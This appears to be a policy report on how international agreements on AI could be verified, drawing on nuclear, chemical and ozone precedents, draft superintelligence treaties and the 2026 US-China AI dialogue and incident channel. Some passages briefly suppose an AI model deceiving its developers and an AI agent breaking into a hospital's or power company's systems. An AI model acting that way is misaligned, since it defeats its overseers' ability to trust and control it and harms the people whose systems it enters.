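If a government objects mainly to unfair rules, it should consent when the rules become fairer, even if the threats and rewards it faces have not changed. It should also accept equally intrusive inspections from a body it considers fair. If it mainly wants to keep an option open, it should consent when a threat recedes or a reward appears, whether or not the rules have changed.

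| State | What changed first | What it then accepted | What it still refused in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | Military rule ended, their rivalry faded, suppliers tightened their terms, and the two founded a joint inspectorate | Safeguards on all nuclear material (1994); the treaty (1995 and 1998) | Additional Protocol |
| Egypt | Peace with Israel in 1979; a wish to buy reactors | The treaty (1981) | Additional Protocol, Chemical Weapons Convention |
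| India | An American offer of nuclear trade (2005 to 2008) | Safeguards on reactors it chose; a narrow Protocol (2014) | The treaty; inspection of military plants |

The treaty's text stayed the same, so a fairer treaty can't explain any of these decisions. India is the clearest case. The United States persuaded the other nuclear suppliers to exempt India from their usual rules, and in return India opened its civilian reactors to inspection. The exemption made the system less equal, but it largely satisfied India, which was now treated much like the five recognised powers. India seems to have objected to its own rank as much as to the unequal system.

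The South American case supports the fairness explanation more, because the inspectors changed too. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina founded a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. ABACC says this bilateral commitment made the later agreement with the IAEA possible. According to Marzo (2025), the agency has carried out more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced. Governments that accept surprise visits from each other are not opposed to inspection itself. But Brazil and Argentina had also stopped fearing each other by then, so we can't tell from their record whether a joint inspectorate would have been enough during the rivalry.

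The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a further test because it has no privileged class of members. Argentina, Brazil and India all joined at the start. India declared a stockpile it had previously denied having and destroyed it under international inspection by 2009. This supports India's claim that it objects to unequal rules, though chemical weapons mattered far less to India than nuclear ones. Egypt stayed out, objecting that Israel has not ratified the convention. Equal rules do not help Egypt if they do not bind its rival.

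Brazil and Argentina's continuing refusal of the Additional Protocol is harder to interpret, because the reward for accepting it shrank. In 2010 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, was considering making the Protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing equipment. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the draft rule would accept the Brazilian-Argentine arrangement instead, and according to the Cyber Policy Portal, the group recognised the arrangement as equivalent in June 2011. Costa finds that in the 2000s Brazil was seeking technological autonomy and status, while Argentina wanted export markets. The Protocol was therefore worth little to Argentina, since accepting it opened no new markets.

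Argentina may soon provide better evidence. bne IntelliNews' *Russia-Argentina nuclear cooperation grinds to halt as Milei pivots to US* (2026) describes how President Javier Milei has moved the country's nuclear cooperation from Russia towards the United States. If Argentina now accepts the Protocol without progress on disarmament, that would show it was willing to drop its objection in return for other benefits. In mid-2026 the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor was still urging Argentina to accept the Protocol.

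The evidence so far suggests that when these states joined depended more on threats and rewards than on fairness. Fairness had more to do with what happened afterwards, when the leading powers asked for more. In an AI agreement, further demands would come quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If research continued at that pace, a training limit would have to fall by a factor of 27 in three years to keep blocking the same systems, and each reduction would be a new demand on states that already resented the first one.

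### Technical assistance

The IAEA helps its members with radiotherapy, crop breeding, water surveys and nuclear power. The OPCW trains chemists and emergency workers. Wasil and colleagues conclude from such examples that agreements use shared benefits to attract and keep members, but they don't test whether the benefits changed any government's decision.

There are good reasons to doubt that states accept much more inspection in return for this assistance. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund is worth roughly €100 million a year and serves about 150 countries, an average of less than €1 million each. IAEA members can receive help without accepting the strictest safeguards. Argentina's technical assistance agreement took effect in February 1991, according to the IAEA, three years before safeguards covered all its nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan also belong to the agency without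 having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Assistance may increase the risk of weapons development that inspections are meant to control. The political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that states receiving IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The assistance need not be the cause, since governments that want weapons may seek out such help, but a supplier would be unwise to assume that it reduces a recipient's interest in weapons.

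### The Montreal Protocol's money and trade limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It penalized countries that stayed out and gave poor members help. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties in 1990. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries and importing some products that contained them. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply.

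China and India refused to join at first. They pointed out that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and asked them to pay for the substitutes. In 1990 the parties created a fund to do this, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade limits had been in the text since 1987 without bringing in either country, so the timing suggests that the money persuaded them. However, the limits were also starting to take effect by then.

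The fund gave developing countries a say in its decisions as well as money. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries sit on its executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group. China and India therefore gained some control over the money, and it is impossible to tell from their decisions how much effect the payment had and how much the vote had.

South Korea's decision is better evidence that the trade limits persuaded states to join the Montreal Protocol. It exported large numbers of refrigerators, cars and electronic goods, and by most accounts it joined in 1992 mainly to protect those exports. Cheap substitutes for the controlled chemicals made every government's decision easier, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

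Although governments agreed to the phase-out, the Protocol has no inspectorate, and they report their own production and trade. In 2018 scientists discovered from air measurements that somebody was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The fund had more access to factories because it was paying for results. Under a 1999 agreement, China promised to close its CFC production in return for $150 million, paid in yearly instalments, and let auditors working for the World Bank check its producers' output. This is the most useful precedent here because a non-democratic government accepted outside checks on named factories in exchange for money that depended on passing them.

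### American pressure for nuclear commitments

Gibbons, in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, credits decades of American effort for the many states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreed to make it permanent in 1995 and accepted the Additional Protocol. American officials used methods ranging from visits and patient persuasion to aid, trade and threats. States closely tied to the American-led order needed less persuading than others. Shaw (2022), reviewing the book in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, says it fills a serious gap because scholars had not adequately explained adherence.

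Individual cases support the argument. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and gave up a French plant for extracting plutonium soon afterwards, while the United States was threatening to withhold reactor finance and reconsider the two countries' alliance. South Korea depended on American troops for its defence, so the threat to the alliance was hard to ignore.

The effect of American pressure across all the members is harder to judge, because most of them had no prospect of building a bomb and might have joined anyway, and because American officials chose which governments to press. Cuba brought an Additional Protocol into force in 2004 despite hostile relations with the United States. Egypt receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid but has not accepted one, partly because the United States has never made the aid depend on it.

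Great powers also exempt friendly states. The United States stopped pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and Egypt has cited Israel's absence ever since. India received an exemption in 2008. An individual exemption is often good diplomacy, but each one gives other governments a reason to call the system unfair.

Gibbons also warns that the system may collapse if American leadership fades. Any AI agreement that relies on pressure faces the same danger, because governments that joined under pressure have less reason to stay when it stops.

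### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Their draft, published in November 2025, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, whichever country it was in.

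The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council. Each could veto decisions of the technical staff, and together they could amend the agreement without other members' votes. Other members could propose amendments and attend a conference every three years. However, the council members would pay the regular budget, so joining would cost other states little.

The draft offers members monitored access to AI chips and denies chips to outsiders. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Members could impose sanctions on any state that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined, and could sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort. The draft is this severe because Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China paused, the next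 developer would overtake them, probably within a couple of years.

The draft is more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its training limit also applies to the two leading states, but it still favours them in several ways. Owners could keep using their existing models, which by mid-2025 included 50 to 100 trained above the new limit, most of them American or Chinese. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly privileges states that tested a bomb before 1967. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive monitoring, which Scher and colleagues concede states may see as unfair. A challenge inspection would need the agreement of the whole council, so either leading state could block one on its own territory, while any other member might face up to 20 a year.

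### What a coalition could share

AI leaders could offer benefits such as chips, computing time, the use of models and help after an AI incident. Chips are the most attractive of these to a government that wants its own industry. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000. At that price, 1,000 chips for each of 50 countries would cost about $1.6 billion, not counting buildings or power. The Montreal fund has spent several billion dollars over three decades, so two rich governments could afford this.

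But a coalition that gave chips away would have to inspect them, as the IAEA inspects the reactors that its members are allowed to import. On the draft's assumptions, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, so 1,000 would take about 12 days.

Remote computing time avoids that problem, since the chips remain in a data centre the coalition already monitors. But it leaves the recipient dependent on the provider, which can cut off access during an unrelated dispute. A government that has seen the leading powers exempt their friends and punish others would give little weight to a promise of access. The benefit would be more valuable if there were several providers in different countries, or if only a vote of the members could suspend access.

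An illustrative calculation shows how benefits, restrictions and fairness interact. Suppose a government would lose 6 units of value by joining, because it gives up some freedom of action, and 10 by being excluded if every chip supplier took part. The loss from exclusion shrinks in proportion to the coalition's share of the chip supply, so the government joins once that share exceeds 60 per cent. Aid worth 2 units lowers the threshold to 40 per cent. If the government considers the terms humiliating and its loss from joining rises to 9, the threshold rises to 70 per cent even with the aid. A coalition without China would struggle to maintain such shares for long, because China makes AI chips and could sell them to the excluded states.

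### Can restrictions destroy the legitimacy they need?

A two-power coalition that withholds chips and threatens air strikes may get signatures from governments that reject its authority. Those governments would then have to enforce the rules. The draft requires members to find every cluster of more than 16 chips on their territory, and foreign satellites can't detect a cluster that small. The coalition would therefore depend on local police, customs officers and tax records, and a resentful government could tell its officials not to search thoroughly.

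Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that resentment would matter less than fear of superintelligence. They expect other countries to join once they understand the danger, with rewards and sanctions for those that hesitate. A government that believed a secret project abroad could kill its citizens would have its own reason to search for small clusters. The draft's harsh measures would then apply to a few holdouts. This reply depends on a belief that few governments held in 2025, and Scher and colleagues write that the United States and China did not yet hold it strongly enough to agree to a halt.

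A second reply is that nearly every country accepted the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, and few now call them illegitimate. The limits came with extra time to comply, a fund and a shared vote over the money. Non-parties that met the Protocol's standards could also keep trading, so countries were penalised for failing to meet the standards rather than for refusing to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar option for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not sign as a state. Taiwan would declare itself bound and admit inspectors. Extending that option to every government would let a state such as India accept monitoring without endorsing a council it had no part in.

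So restrictions don't necessarily destroy legitimacy, but they damage it more when outsiders have no vote and no way to escape the restrictions through good conduct. Giving outsiders both would reduce the leaders' security only slightly, though it would take away some of their control.

### A UN inspectorate or the leading powers' own

A second draft treaty has almost the same training limits and the same ban on chip sales to outsiders, but different institutions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The draft gives every member one vote in a conference that sets policy. A 15-member council oversees the inspectors. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on this council, the conference elects the other ten members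 by region, and no member has a veto.

| | UN-style body | Inspectorate of the two leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Trust among other states | Higher, since they vote and can supply inspectors | Lower, since the two approve their training runs |
| Trust between the two leaders | Each may doubt staff it did not choose | Each relies on its own experts |
| Speed | A majority can order a challenge inspection | Fast if both agree, impossible if either refuses |
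| Secrets | More nationalities handle data, but the agency withholds training details unless it finds a breach | The two leaders receive all the data collected |

The two leaders' inspectorate would be slower in the hardest cases than it looks. If the United States suspected a site in China, China could veto the challenge inspection. In the UN-style council, eight votes out of 15 would be enough to send inspectors, even if both leaders objected. The two countries accepted a comparable risk, at least on paper, when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

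Larger bodies can still be slow. The IAEA's board took more than three years to report Iran to the Security Council after its secret sites were exposed in 2002. But the voting rule matters more than the number of members. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that decides everything by consensus and can't expel a member. By contrast, the OPCW's members elect its council, and Russia lost its seat in a vote.

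Both designs could expose secrets. A French or South Korean developer would have good reason to object to the leaders' inspectorate, because the developer would have to show its training code and data to the governments of its main competitors. The UN-style agency would keep that information from other states unless it found a breach. But spies can use UN inspections too, as the CIA did in Iraq, and neither the United States nor China would want an international staff to learn where its military computing is.

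The leaders could inspect each other directly and leave oversight of the other states to a body in which those states vote. Each leader's own inspectors would carry out the checks it cares about most, and smaller states would not need American and Chinese permission to train a model. Smaller states could still complain that the leaders had arranged a separate system for themselves. Publishing the results of the leaders' mutual inspections, or letting the wider body attend some of them, would partly address that complaint.

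Some states might also inspect each other, as Brazil and Argentina do with their nuclear facilities, with an international agency checking the results. That system was still working in late 2026, when ABACC hosted the IAEA and both governments for their regular liaison meeting (ABACC, 2026). It suits neighbours that have similar facilities and some reason to watch each other. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which both want to become centres of AI computing, might fit. Most countries have no such partner and would have to accept inspectors from further away.

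## What the United States and China have accepted on AI

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had agreed to let the other inspect, audit or count anything connected with AI. Their presidents had met three times that year and agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the American government, they also agreed that people must stay involved in major military action. These are all political commitments, and no inspector or international body checks whether either government keeps them.

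### Three summits, two sets of texts

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, and neither government's account of the summit mentioned AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) lists the Middle East, Ukraine and Korea among the subjects of the talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) gives details on beef, poultry and Boeing aircraft.

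The dialogue became public on 19 May, when a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, answering a question, said that the two presidents had agreed to it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government issued no matching statement, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* interprets as an early sign that the two governments were not equally prepared. But that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

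Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Both governments announced a channel for this after the summit, but their texts differ. The table compares the Chinese list of outcomes, from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with the American fact sheet, as quoted in War on the Rocks and in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

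| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say SI instead of AI | Does not mention this |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts may mean the same thing. But neither defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or names the offices that would send and receive reports. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's records, an official who didn't want to report it could argue that no superintelligence was involved.

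The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to "serious incidents". That wording would probably exclude a case like the Medicare breach. He presented the channel as agreed, but said only that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

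Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations in general, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On AI, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

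### The understanding on military AI

Bessent claimed much more for the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he told a television interviewer the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said in the interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. A drone that picks its own target during an operation ordered by a general would satisfy the first rule but break the second, broader one.

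Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account mentions human control but no military limits, and raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. At the end of November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

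In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent by affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A rule for all major operations would go much further, if China agrees that it exists. It would also be almost impossible to monitor from outside, since a missile strike looks the same whether an officer or a computer program ordered it. Foreign inspectors would have to examine military command systems, which are among the last things either state would open to inspection.

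It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue's November exchange separately from the summit. The presidents' next chance to clarify these matters was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump said Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### What the American government learns from its own companies

A government can report only the incidents it knows about. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin argue that the more urgent problem with the new channel is that AI companies in the United States and China do not currently give their governments the information the channel would carry.

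American officials want information from China without demanding much more of their own companies. Bessent said in September that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Trump wrote before the same summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

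No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Lee and Hedlin note that two bills that would change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. California and New York have their own reporting laws, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within about 72 hours. But these reports go to state authorities, so the federal government would still need a way to get them quickly enough to warn China.

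The US federal government relies mostly on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Security agencies then test it, mainly for its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The order rejects compulsory licensing, and Asia Society describes the process as contested and incomplete.

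The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing these models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their systems, but it cannot stop a release. Its position within the government is weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the new order.

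CAISI also has little money. Lee and Hedlin put its budget at $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. They cite Stanford's count of 59 notable American models released in the previous year. If CAISI tested all 59 and did nothing else, it could spend about $250,000 on each. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million.

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits the companies to find and fix safety problems, but Lee and Hedlin observe that it sets no deadlines and does not require the companies to report those problems to regulators. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, cyberattacks and other AI incidents. That work is directly relevant to the channel, but the Force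 is not a regulator, and somebody else would have to make its recommendations compulsory.

The United States has more power over its AI companies than this suggests. In 2026 the government used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, because it feared that foreign adversaries could get around the model's safeguards. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The government can therefore act forcefully once it knows of a danger, and it knows a lot about a few dangers, but it has no routine way to learn about the rest.

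### What the Chinese government learns

China already makes companies register and test their models. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. The earliest rules were meant to control what AI systems put online, so officials probably learn more from the resulting filings about a chatbot's political answers than about whether it can help design a virus. More recent requirements from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, cover safety testing, model tracing and protection against loss of control.

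Chinese companies' reporting duties after an incident are less clear. GCSP says that China's frameworks require rapid reports of serious incidents, but it discusses laws, technical standards and company policies together without always saying which are compulsory. Lee and Hedlin say that China has substantial regulation but conclude that its companies do not supply what the channel needs. Their conclusion is more convincing, because companies could comply with a rule to report cyberattacks or forbidden content without telling the government that a model had deceived its developers.

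Authority in China is divided as well. The internet regulator shares supervision with the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. Asia Society says the foreign ministry, the security ministries and the army also have a stake. None of them is a specialised testing agency like CAISI. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models, let alone its internal records.

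| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Voluntary, mainly on cyberattacks | Compulsory, at first mainly on content |
| Specialised testing agency | CAISI, with a small budget and no power over releases | None |
| Incident reports to the national government | No specific federal duty | Some rules, of uncertain scope |
| Power over companies | Strong in particular areas, such as exports | Broad, but divided among agencies |

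China could correct its weakness faster once its leadership decided to. Officials from the internet regulator and the planning commission have already visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. The Chinese company Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI have proposed a framework for this. A developer could publish a "green" model in full. It would release a "yellow" model in stages or keep it on its own servers while testing continued, and hold back a "red" one pending review.

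Those visits seem inconsistent with Trump's claim, before the September summit, that leaving AI exactly where it is was "China's position also". Xi spoke in Washington of keeping AI under human control and did not repeat the claim. China does want to develop AI quickly, and its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Chinese state media have accused the United States of using AI safety as cover for a geopolitical blockade. China would therefore probably reject a slowdown proposed by the United States, but it may still delay particular Chinese models for its own reasons.

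### What could travel through the channel

When a company's AI systems cause a serious incident abroad, the other government receives a report only if the company notices the incident, tells its own government, and that government passes the report on. If each step happened half the time, only one incident in eight would be reported to the other government. A law that made companies report every incident they noticed would raise this to one in four. Lee and Hedlin are right that domestic law matters, but most incidents would still go unreported to the other government unless companies also looked harder for them and governments were more willing to share reports.

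The channel could also carry questions, a use Lee and Hedlin do not discuss. If China noticed an American AI agent inside a power company's network, it could ask whether the intrusion was an attack or an accident. To answer, the US government would have to identify the developer, get the records within hours and persuade China that the answer was true, but it would not need a standing report. This use may be more valuable than learning from other people's accidents, because a government that believes it is under attack needs information sooner.

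### Confidence-building instead of arms control

Erica Lonergan argues in War on the Rocks that the current steps should be judged as confidence-building measures, in which rivals voluntarily share information so that neither starts a war by accident. She thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control, because they limit nothing, leave the balance of power unchanged, and include no verification or enforcement.

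Her main precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries agreed to add permanent centres for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to crises involving computer networks. President Barack Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election. Over fifty years the arrangement expanded to cover new subjects without either side giving up weapons in return.

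Lonergan also argues that AI needs something similar. She writes that in the spring of 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to fighting each other because of an intelligence report that an AI system had produced and that turned out to be wrong. Although both governments want to win the AI race, neither wants to fight over a machine's mistake. An agreement that only helps them avoid such a war requires much less trust than a limit on training would.

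She concedes that voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped supplying information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Negotiations can also become an end in themselves. Even so, she thinks agreed habits have some value when a state breaks them, because the breach may warn others early.

China's record with crisis lines is worse than the Soviet record Lonergan relies on. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line meant for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China had suspended several dialogues with the United States in 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who recounts both episodes in the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, warns that an AI hotline could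 go unused in the same way.

The United States has also let an AI dialogue with China lapse. Officials from the two countries first met in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the US presidency changed hands. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, since diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without the agencies that understand advanced models.

Governments could reduce the risk of messages on the AI channel going unanswered by using it every week for minor notices. Staff on both sides would know each other, and an unanswered message would stand out. A line reserved for emergencies is more likely to go unanswered, because refusing to answer is a way of showing anger.

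### A joint paper on verification

Five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers on how the two countries could go beyond confidence-building. The paper draws lessons from past cooperation and examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into specific, checkable claims.

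The Shenzhen understanding shows why that step is needed, because "humans stay in control" is too vague to check. A claim such as "every model we release that took more than 10^26 operations to train has first passed a test for help with biological weapons" is much easier to check because it specifies the models, the test and the order of events. GCSP reports that Chinese, South Korean and draft American rules all refer to thresholds near that size, so the two governments might agree on the number.

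Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. The biological test illustrates how they might fit together. Under oversight, auditors whom both governments accept would read the test records and question the staff. Proof, such as a cryptographic commitment made at the time of the test, could then show that the company had released the model it tested. The two sides would need infrastructure, such as monitoring devices in data centres, to find a large model that the company had never mentioned.

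The precedents between the two countries favour oversight. China has admitted chemical inspectors and foreign reviewers of its nuclear regulator, and in 2022 it let American inspectors examine the audit papers of Chinese companies. It has much less experience with foreign measuring devices, and neither government would readily trust one that the other had built. Shih and colleagues therefore also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. They stress that some methods are more mature than others and that workable arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

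The paper matters politically because Chinese and Western experts put their names to a common framework on a subject officials had avoided. It does not commit either government, and experts in unofficial dialogues may be too hopeful. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue. The second group thought progress more feasible on nearly every topic. The former officials gave better than even odds only to nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Kimmel recruited the thirteen mostly through his own contacts, so the ratings are weak evidence, but the gap between the groups fits negotiators' long-standing complaint that unofficial dialogues are too optimistic.

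### Whether the United States will go further

The best reason to expect more from Washington is that American AI companies keep causing incidents abroad. The government proposed the channel and has begun to build the testing and reporting arrangements that would make the channel useful. The president can agree to the channel and to an exchange of testing methods without the Senate's consent. The new Congress could also revive the stalled reporting bills, at least one of which, the FRONTIER Act, has support from both parties.

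The best reason to expect little is that Trump believes the United States is ahead and sees most constraints as a threat to that lead. Bessent shares this view, and said after Shenzhen that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The administration also keeps its standard for judging cyber capabilities classified, because the threshold could reveal how the United States attacks and defends networks. American officials could hardly show that test to China, and the other advanced US testing programme, on nuclear weapons, is top secret.

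Biological and chemical weapons are a more promising subject, since neither government wants terrorists to have them. Kimmel's experts rated AI's contribution to such weapons among the best topics once they weighed importance as well as feasibility. Asia Society likewise says that risks from weapons of mass destruction could be the easiest early agenda for technical exchange. It expects a modest set of arrangements to take at least one or two years.

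### Whether China will go further

China has some strong reasons to accept more. It already requires its companies to register their models, so it could share some information without a new law. It would also learn how the leading American laboratories test their systems, which Sheehan says Chinese researchers began studying later. Equal standing with the United States also matters to Beijing. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*).

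China may be less willing to give inspectors access to its data centres. Kimmel thinks it may treat AI as it treats nuclear weapons, and see proposals to declare compute and pause training as a disguised attempt to hold it back. Inspectors would also learn how far Chinese computing lags behind. Bessent thinks the country is "probably many years behind" in chips. He has an interest in saying so, which gives Beijing another reason not to let Americans measure the gap.

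The United States could try to change that calculation by offering chips. Sheehan opposes this because he thinks a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. This is a good objection to trading chips for safety research, but it is weaker for inspections, because inspectors can count chips or read test records whatever the host's motives are, and China has opened factories and audit papers in return for commercial benefits before.

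But the offer is losing value. Trump has refused to sell China anything better than Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, and Bessent reports few Chinese orders even for that, as companies try to build their own supply. The November rules also cut off part of the rented computing power. If China comes to depend on its own chips, Washington will have less to offer in return for access, and the Chinese government will have more chips to hide from anyone trying to count them.

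## What other states have accepted on AI

By early December 2026, no government outside the European Union had agreed to let an international body inspect or audit its work on AI. Governments had voted for or signed many texts on AI, including one binding treaty, but most of these require no information, and most of the rest require reports that nobody checks. The strongest checks come from EU law and from the conditions of American export licences, which companies in two Gulf monarchies accepted in return for chips.

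| Date | Instrument | Who accepted it | Inspection, audit or reporting | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | US-led declaration on military AI | 58 states by late 2024 | None | No |
| Sep 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU had ratified by October 2026 | Reporting by governments | Yes, once in force |
| Nov 2024 | International network of AI safety institutes | 9 countries and the EU at its launch | None; members run joint tests | No |
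| Feb 2025 | G7 Hiroshima Process reporting framework | About 20 companies and other organisations in the first round | Reporting by companies | No |
| Aug 2025 | UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI | UN General Assembly, without a vote | None | No |
| Nov 2025 | American approval of chip sales to the Gulf | State-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Reporting, with American checks | Yes, on the companies |
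| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | 167 states in favour | None | No |
| Feb 2026 | A Coruña document on military AI | 35 states | None | No |
| Aug 2026 | Start of the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 27 EU members | Evaluation of models; incident reporting | Yes, as EU law |
| Nov 2026 | Mandate for talks on autonomous weapons | Parties to the UN weapons convention, by consensus | None yet | Undecided |
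| Nov 2026 | Russian draft resolution on civilian AI | 79 states in favour, in committee | None | No |

The two sets of rules with real checks have few participants, and refusing to comply with either has serious consequences. A developer that defies the Commission can lose the European market, and a Gulf company that breaks its licence can lose its supply of chips. This fits the record of aviation and bank audits, though two cases are weak evidence.

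States may decline to endorse an AI agreement even when it contains no checks. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments at a military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a non-binding document, whereas 61 had endorsed its predecessor in Seoul in 2024. The United States did not endorse the 2026 document, although it had launched its own declaration on military AI in 2023. Neither text provided for inspections, so a fear of exposing secrets can't explain the US reversal, and the change of president is a better explanation.

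### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Legal scholars generally count it as the first binding international treaty on AI. It commits governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

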